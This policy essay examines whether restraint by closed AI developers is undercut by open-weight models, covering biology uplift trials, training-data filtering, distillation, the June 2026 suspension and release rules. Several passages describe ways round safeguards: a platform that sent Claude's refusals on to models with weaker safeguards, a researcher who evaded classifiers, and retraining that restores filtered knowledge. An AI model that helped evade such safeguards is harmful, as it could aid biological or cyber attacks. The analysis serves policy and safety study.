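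Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the comparison is weak evidence. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

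The partial results favour AI a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. They also succeeded at this about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it, though the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Their estimate for the whole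 sequence of three core tasks was 1.32, so multiplying the per-task estimate across the three tasks, which gives 2.7, would overstate the effect.

The models didn't help more partly because they often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't tell. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source, probably because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. People who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells.

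AI makes a much larger difference to biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biosecurity questions and computer tasks. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to more than 17% with AI models, and the researchers estimate that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate. On three of the four tests with an expert comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

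The two studies measure different things, so 4.16 and 1.4 aren't directly comparable. Together they suggest that AI can give a beginner much of an expert's knowledge but not much of an expert's practical ability. The laboratory result matters more to the question of restraint, because infecting people takes practical work as well as correct answers.

The laboratory trial may understate how much models can help, for two reasons. First, in Zhang and colleagues' study, the models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the most out of them. A trained biologist who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question might gain much more. Second, the best models in the laboratory trial came out in mid-2025, and anyone can now download a model that is probably more capable in general, such as GLM-5.2.

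### Scientists who were refused

The people most likely to succeed in making a pathogen with a model's help already work in laboratories. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The same research can also lead to vaccines. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company couldn't say whether the scientists intended harm.

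One biology case is closer to direct evidence of displacement than anything public about hacking. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a scientist who wanted help with a grant application for work to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the project to a military research institute. Claude's biology classifier blocked the request in May 2026.

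The scientist had reached Claude through another company's platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, the platform automatically sent it to models with weaker safeguards. In the ledger's terms, s is close to 1 for users of such a platform, because switching takes no effort. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned under new identities, so k didn't fall to zero.

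It isn't clear from Singh's account whether the other models were open-weight or whether one of them helped with this application. The operator may have built the system mainly for ordinary customers who were tired of refusals. Even so, a person doesn't have to be determined or skilled to get around a refusal if a platform does it for them.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Safety classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, so they used its weaker ones. Claude helped with planning, data analysis and writing.

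Whether that mattered depends on how useful the weaker models were. *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic thinks older models such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biology, but that newer ones can. If so, the classifiers prevented most of the harm even though the researcher carried on, because the weaker models were a poor substitute. But Anthropic is judging its own products, and the researcher's thousands of messages suggest the weaker models were of some use. Open-weight models will also become a better substitute as they catch up with the newer Claude models.

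### How biology differs from hacking

| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker needs besides a model | Computers and a harness | A laboratory, materials, practical skill and time |
| Number of attackers | Many, and crime can pay for the attacks | Few |
| How defenders repair a weakness | A software fix, sometimes within days | Vaccines and treatments, usually after months or years |
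| Worst case | Long failures of essential services | A pandemic |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | Difficult, because programmers need much of it | Easier, because most users don't need it |

Physical bottlenecks limit how much switching models can matter. Hong and colleagues gave all 153 participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and 144 still didn't complete the core sequence. The study also tested the steps separately, so the nine who succeeded hadn't shown that they could set up a laboratory and run a whole project. An attacker who moves from a closed model to an open-weight one still has to do both.

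Some of these bottlenecks also give someone a chance to check what the attacker is doing. Many companies that make DNA to order screen the requested sequences for dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. They can refuse an order whichever AI model the customer used, so screening keeps working even after open-weight models can give dangerous advice. If some suppliers don't screen, however, attackers could move their orders to them. The laboratory trial didn't test DNA screening, because the researchers supplied the DNA.

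Screening also matters because chatbots aren't the only AI systems involved. Biological design tools are models trained on genetic sequences or protein structures, and scientists use them to design new proteins or predict the effects of a change. One of Anthropic's five cases involved redesigning toxins by computer. Many design tools are already free to download, so withholding a chatbot doesn't stop anyone from getting them, though it may deny a beginner help in using them. Design tools could also make screening harder, because a list of known dangers can't include every new design.

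Biology has far fewer attackers than cyber-offence. Ransomware can make money, but few people or governments would gain from an epidemic that might reach their own families or citizens. Having fewer attackers makes it more practical to investigate individuals, as Anthropic did before sharing its findings with governments and other AI companies. Mint notes that experts interviewed by the BBC wanted more attention to finding and prosecuting people who misuse AI.

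But a scientist who works with a private copy of an open-weight model leaves no messages for a developer to find. If only a handful of users worldwide are dangerous, failing to detect one of them is serious, even if the open-weight model gives that person no better advice than Claude would have.

**Repair** is slower in biology, so delaying a model's release gives less protection. Mozilla could send hundreds of fixes to Firefox users in a single release. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccines were authorised almost 11 months after the virus's genome was published, faster than any earlier vaccine. Giving vaccine researchers a model six months before everyone else might speed up their work, but the researchers wouldn't know which virus to prepare for. The time would be more useful for measures that work against many threats, such as better DNA screening, disease monitoring and stocks of protective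 equipment.

Restraint also hinders defenders in biology. CBS News reports that Claude Fable 5 restricts a wide range of biology questions with both good and harmful uses. A vaccine laboratory that can't get vetted access may lose useful help, much as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers of open-weight models can filter the training data by removing documents about a dangerous subject before training. A user with the weights can undo refusal training, but a filtered model never learned the material, so the user would have to train the model on it.

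In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Their first filter searched every document for technical terms related to biological threats and flagged fewer than 10% of them. The strictest version removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a second program read the flagged documents for the last part of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

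They measured the result with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in unrelated subjects didn't suffer.

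The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. They trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 training steps, and the filtering remained effective. Users could typically undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. This result is the best evidence so far that a developer can build a lasting safeguard into an open-weight model. But the retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a state or a rich group could train for far longer.

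Filtering also leaves a gap, because the models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, and the strongest combination of attacks in the study defeated every safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information with a search tool could also read it without the model's help. That is only partly reassuring, because people can't always use what they can look up. Zhang and colleagues' control group had full internet access and still answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. A filtered model might still explain a difficult paper to somebody who couldn't follow it alone.

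The method may also not work for the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study, which might let it work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that light filtering isn't enough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data in training, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data OpenAI hadn't reduced in this way. This is unsurprising because half of a large collection of papers can still cover nearly everything in it. Other differences between the two models may also have affected the result.

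Closed developers could use filtering too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the dangerous material and then connect it to a database of that material for vetted users only. A stolen copy of the model would then be less dangerous than if the model had been trained on the material.

Filtering suits biology better because the dangerous knowledge is a fairly small, specialised part of what a model learns. Most customers will never ask how a virus becomes more transmissible, but hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model can also practise hacking on a computer, as Z.ai had GLM-5.3 do, and so learn skills missing from its training documents, but it can't practise growing cells in the same way.

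Moonshot has tried filtering training data to limit a model's hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed cyber-related data and practice environments from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 4 November 2026. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor. Nobody had independently verified these results. The filtered model's score is also far above the chance-level scores in the biology study, though the tests and models were very different.

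Even good filtering protects people only if every developer of a strong open-weight model does it. If one developer leaves the dangerous material in, an attacker can download that model. Closed developers face the same displacement problem, but the largest open-weight models still come from few enough developers that an agreement between them is conceivable.

### What a small amount of displacement could cost

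The laboratory trial suggests a way to estimate what is at stake. Suppose attackers make N serious attempts in some period, each with a chance p of success without AI. Suppose a closed model multiplies that chance by u, and the best open-weight substitute multiplies it by v. If restraint makes every attacker use the substitute, then

**successful attacks prevented = N × p × (u − v)**

**successful attacks that AI still adds = N × p × (v − 1)**

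In the ledger, the effectiveness of the substitute, c, is (v − 1) / (u − 1). If u is 1.4, the trial's estimate for a typical task, and v is 1.3, then c is 0.75, so three-quarters of the risk that the closed model would have added remains.

In an invented example, attackers make 20 serious attempts in ten years, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills five million people. Without AI, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths. Without restraint, the closed model would add 40,000. If restraint leads attackers to switch to the open-weight substitute, AI still adds 30,000, so restraint prevents 10,000 deaths.

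Most of that toll doesn't depend on AI, because the laboratory work is the main obstacle and modestly better advice doesn't remove it. Physical bottlenecks weaken displacement in biology, so switching from one model to another only changes an attacker's chance of success from 0.14% to 0.13%. Yet the part of the toll that moves to the substitute model is still 30,000 expected deaths, because a pandemic can kill so many people and nobody can repair the damage with an update. A similarly small change in a ransomware gang's success rate would hardly be noticeable.

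The result depends heavily on u. If newer models tripled an attacker's chances and the substitute multiplied them by 2.5, c would still be 0.75, but AI would add 150,000 expected deaths after the switch instead of 30,000. The value of u could be that high for skilled scientists. They already have the laboratory and the practical training, can recognise a wrong answer, and are unlikely to give up after a refusal. Hong and colleagues' estimate comes from beginners using older models, so it doesn't measure how much such a scientist would gain from a current one.

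## Does restraint slow or speed the open models that follow?

If closed developers show restraint, open developers who train their models on closed models' answers could take longer to catch up. But open developers could also gain customers, or be persuaded to hold back models of their own. There is little evidence on any of these effects. Closed developers can probably make copying harder, but GLM-5.3 suggests that an open developer can train a model to build exploits without copying one that already does.

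### Copying a closed model's answers

Distillation means sending a strong model a huge number of requests and training another model on its answers and, if possible, the written reasoning behind them. Nobody can distil a model they can't query, and a refused request gives them no answer to train on. Withholding a model could therefore slow the spread of its abilities, which would be a benefit of restraint that counts of blocked attacks don't include.

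In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them and redirected its campaign within 24 hours of a new Claude model's release. Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign from 22 April to 5 June.

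If these accusations are right, rivals start copying a new model almost as soon as it goes on sale, so a later release also delays the copying. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copiers' models improved, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to say its competitors depend on its work.

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on Claude's answers about programming and general knowledge. Those answers would contain little about exploits because Claude's classifiers block advanced hacking requests. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5.

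This is plausible, but there are simpler explanations. For example, Moonshot may not have trained K3 much on exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 and K3 both scored zero on Anthropic's internal exploit benchmark, and a lack of access to Claude can't explain Opus 4.6's score. Fable 5 is also unlikely to have been the main source, because Anthropic released it in June, it was offline for about three weeks, and K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot could still have learned a lot from older Claude models.

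### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

Four weeks after K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own testing. On the model's page, Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text.

Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. A separate grader checked that each task was solvable and scored the attempts. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. In a six-hour test on ExploitGym's 869 tasks, GLM-5.2 solved 39 and GLM-5.3 solved 130.

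Exploits suit this kind of training because a computer can check whether one works. The model doesn't need a teacher if it succeeds often enough to learn from its successes, and GLM-5.2 already solved about 4% of the ExploitGym tasks. Withholding Mythos Preview couldn't prevent Z.ai from training a model this way.

Z.ai's account doesn't rule out distillation, though. Post-training can include other models' answers, and Z.ai hasn't disclosed the data it used for GLM-5.3. Anthropic didn't name Z.ai in its February accusation, but any open developer could copy general programming skill from a public model and then teach its own model to build exploits through practice. Classifiers that block hacking requests wouldn't stop the copying, because the copied answers would be about ordinary programming.

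### Can closed developers prevent distillation?

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes stronger defences against copying that Anthropic introduced in October 2026. Customers can no longer edit the history of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning, and a detection system looks for bulk copying. Anthropic also lowers suspected copiers' usage limits and charges them for some requests that return nothing useful. Anthropic says these measures cut the reasoning that copiers can extract by 90% to 99%, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

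Research also suggests that a developer can make its model's answers less useful for training other models. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its reasoning before showing it to the user. The rewritten reasoning was much less useful for training a copy, while the original model's answers stayed as accurate or became slightly better. The method can also leave a detectable signature in a model trained on the rewritten reasoning.

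These defences, too, are weaker if copiers can move to less protected services, so Anthropic asked other American developers and cloud companies to adopt similar ones. Uren doesn't expect the United States to defeat the distillation ecosystem.

Even successful defences against distillation may not delay open models much. In Commey's model, the rates at which attackers can get a substitute by different routes add up. In an invented example, if open developers would match a new capability at a rate of two a year through their own training and one a year through distillation, the average wait would be four months. Preventing 90% of the distillation would extend it to 5.7 months. If distillation contributed only a tenth of the same combined rate, preventing 90% of it would extend the wait to just 4.4 months. These sums treat the two routes as independent, but copied skills can make a developer's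 own training more effective, so the benefit may be larger.

Computing power probably matters as well, and a closed developer's decision to withhold a model doesn't change how much of it each country has. Just Security puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, and attributes this partly to the United States having about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, against China's 14%.

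### The suspension of June 2026

If restraint drives customers to open-weight models, the developers of those models gain revenue and attention that could help them build better ones. June 2026 looks like a good test because two leading closed models were unavailable for about three weeks.

The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell these users apart from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. As the company understood it, the government was worried about a jailbreak that mostly consisted of asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that other public models could find them. Riegler and colleagues report that Washington lifted the order on 30 June after CAISI researchers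 tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had to accept conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity.

OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* quotes Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music company, who said the episode made him see open models as an alternative. It also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, fell from 55% of usage in January to 33% in June.

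The suspension can't be the main cause of that fall, because it only began in June. If the share fell steadily, it was losing about four points a month long before then. Price is a likelier cause. In September, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $3.96 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

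A falling share doesn't mean the closed developers lost business. If OpenRouter's total traffic had doubled between January and June, the closed developers' traffic would have grown by 20%. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Weekly figures would be a much better test of whether the suspension mattered. If it did, the closed share should have dropped faster than before while the models were offline, and recovered at least partly after 30 June.

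Even a clear drop would only show what happens when honest customers suddenly lose a product. It wouldn't show what happens when a classifier refuses a hacker, or when a developer withholds a new model from people who never had access to it.

### Does restraint help open developers compete?

Z.ai used the suspension to sell GLM-5.2. On 14 June, two days before the weights came out, The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) described a pitch based on "supply certainty", meaning that no government or company can switch off a model that runs on the customer's own machines. But Z.ai must have done most of the training before the order, so the suspension gave it a better sales argument for a model that was coming anyway.

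The longer-term effect may be on governments. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that most states can't afford to train their own. They recommend that those states negotiate guaranteed access, run models on hardware they control, and keep open-weight models as a hedge. States that followed this advice would want open-weight models for reasons other than quality or price.

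China is trying to meet that demand. Xi Jinping has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). American companies are responding with their own open models. Zhou reports that the start-up Reflection AI released Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model, in early October, and that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in the company.

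Still, some kinds of restraint help competitors more than others. After a sudden shutdown, customers learn that they can't rely on closed models. They have much less reason to leave if a trusted-access programme admits allied governments and provides access as promised. Open developers also have to make money, and success can lead them to publish less, as it did when Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 only for subscribers.

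### Did Z.ai's delay achieve anything?

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it needed two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls before publishing the weights. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

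Z.ai imitated some of the closed developers' methods while criticising their result. Its slogan was that an open world "must also have an open shield". It published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects and, according to Axios, offered to scan other projects for their maintainers.

Z.ai delayed only the release of the weights. During those two weeks it sold access to the model through its own service, with subscriptions from $18 a month, so it could still screen requests and close accounts. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while the full model's weights were pending.

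For an attacker who wanted a private copy, the delay added little. Without it, the weights would have come out 129 days after Mythos Preview's announcement. *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, from the Italian company noze, gives the release date as 25 August, which makes the wait 140 days. Other accounts give 28 August, which makes it 143. The delay therefore lengthened the wait by 9% to 11%. Z.ai acknowledged that after the release it would have no control over how people used or changed the model. By 2 September, noze had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of Flash. One set of compressed copies had been downloaded 74,544 times.

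Trusted access had no effect on anyone who could run the downloaded model. The extra safety work may have had a more lasting effect if it made the published version refuse more. In *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, Hugging Face user GrizzlyBear5678 complained that the model was too cautious to be useful. That is one person's experience, but it fits with Anthropic's tests of the unmodified model. Such refusals might deter opportunists, but not attackers who can remove them.

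Imitation would matter more if it led to longer delays or weaker hacking skills in published models. There are signs of both. Z.ai has given no date for GLM-5.4's weights, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is unclear how much either company was following the example of closed developers. Z.ai also has a commercial reason to delay, because it can earn more from a model that customers have to rent.

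### Testing open models before release

Governments could make such restraint less dependent on each company's choice. AISI and CAISI showed that testing before release is practical when they published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the model's weights. But neither institute could make Moonshot change its plans.

In June President Trump ordered a voluntary programme for American developers to submit their best models for government review. In August his officials told the companies that it wouldn't cover open-weight models from Chinese rivals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted mandatory reviews of both kinds of model. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that formal regulation would stifle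 innovation and be out of date within 48 hours.

By October no federal law specifically required AI companies to report dangerous capabilities. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, add that CAISI's annual budget was only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for AISI. China requires security tests, but several ministries share the job, and no central body has the expertise to judge the most advanced models.

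The European Union has the clearest legal power. Riegler and colleagues explain that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, evaluate them and, if necessary, restrict their availability. Such a restriction could stop a company from offering a model in Europe, but it couldn't remove copies people had already downloaded.

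With an agreed threshold, developers would know when to hold back the weights. The threshold could, for example, limit how often a model builds a complete exploit on a fixed set of tasks, even after testers remove its safeguards. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in about 12% of attempts on ExploitBench, so a limit at that level would come too late to keep this ability from attackers and could only restrain stronger models. In late November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described developers' duties before release as the next subject for the United States and China to discuss.

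### Duties for companies that host open models

A hosting company can monitor its customers even after the weights are public. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* says that US officials have considered making hosts of Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability for them. Zhou found no comprehensive federal ban on Chinese open-weight models as of mid-October.

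Z.ai uses a private version of this idea in its licence for GLM-5.3, which requires the largest hosts to undergo a security review. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Smaller hosts are exempt, and Flash has an ordinary licence that doesn't require a review. The requirement therefore applies to the companies that probably have the best security teams, but not to those an attacker would be more likely to choose.

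Strict duties could have the same effect. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that if regulation scares the biggest cloud companies away from Chinese models, start-ups will go to "sketchier providers". Some attackers would presumably do the same.

The restrictions closest to taking effect concern government purchases. Global Times reports that the Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products. A proposed section of the defence budget law would bar the Pentagon from using models made by ten Chinese companies, or models derived from them. The China FIREWALL Act, a bill from October, would extend a similar ban across the federal government. These measures may protect official data, but they don't stop criminals from downloading DeepSeek's models.

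In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Chips are one candidate because developers need them for training and attackers need them to run the largest models. But tighter chip controls may make China less willing to cooperate on model releases.

### Talks between the United States and China

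Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so limits on their release would need Chinese support. In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

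Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened its controls on technology exports. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on minimum guardrails but gives no terms, and the other accounts don't confirm this. On the same day, Trump told the summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Sharing test methods might help each government recognise a dangerous model, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to withhold its weights.

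### Why limits on open weights might fail or do harm

Like data filtering, a limit on releases works only while every capable developer respects it. If five developers could publish a dangerous model and each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back is only 59%. Competition could make this worse, because the last company to publish would lose customers to the others. But an agreement that one company broke after a year would still have given defenders an extra year.

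Limits are weaker when only one country imposes them. The Decoder argues that an American ban on Chinese models would do little to reduce the cyber risk, because the weights would remain available elsewhere. Criminals would still have the models, and only law-abiding companies would lose them.

Woodward and Rogoyski find that open-weight models are a more capable hedge than many people assume, but also more politically exposed. Allies could lose more than Americans, because a country that had lost Fable 5 in June and then came under pressure to give up Chinese open models would depend almost entirely on Washington's permission.

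The companies involved have a financial interest in how open models are regulated. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, which undercut their prices. OpenAI had also signed a public letter against regulating open weights. Many of the letter's other supporters make money from open models.

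Small defenders would lose the most from a blanket ban, because they often can't get vetted access and may need to keep evidence on their own machines, as Hugging Face did. A limit that applied only to models stronger than those already public would let them keep using GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. They would still fall behind larger organisations with access to the best closed models, unless developers or governments gave them access too.
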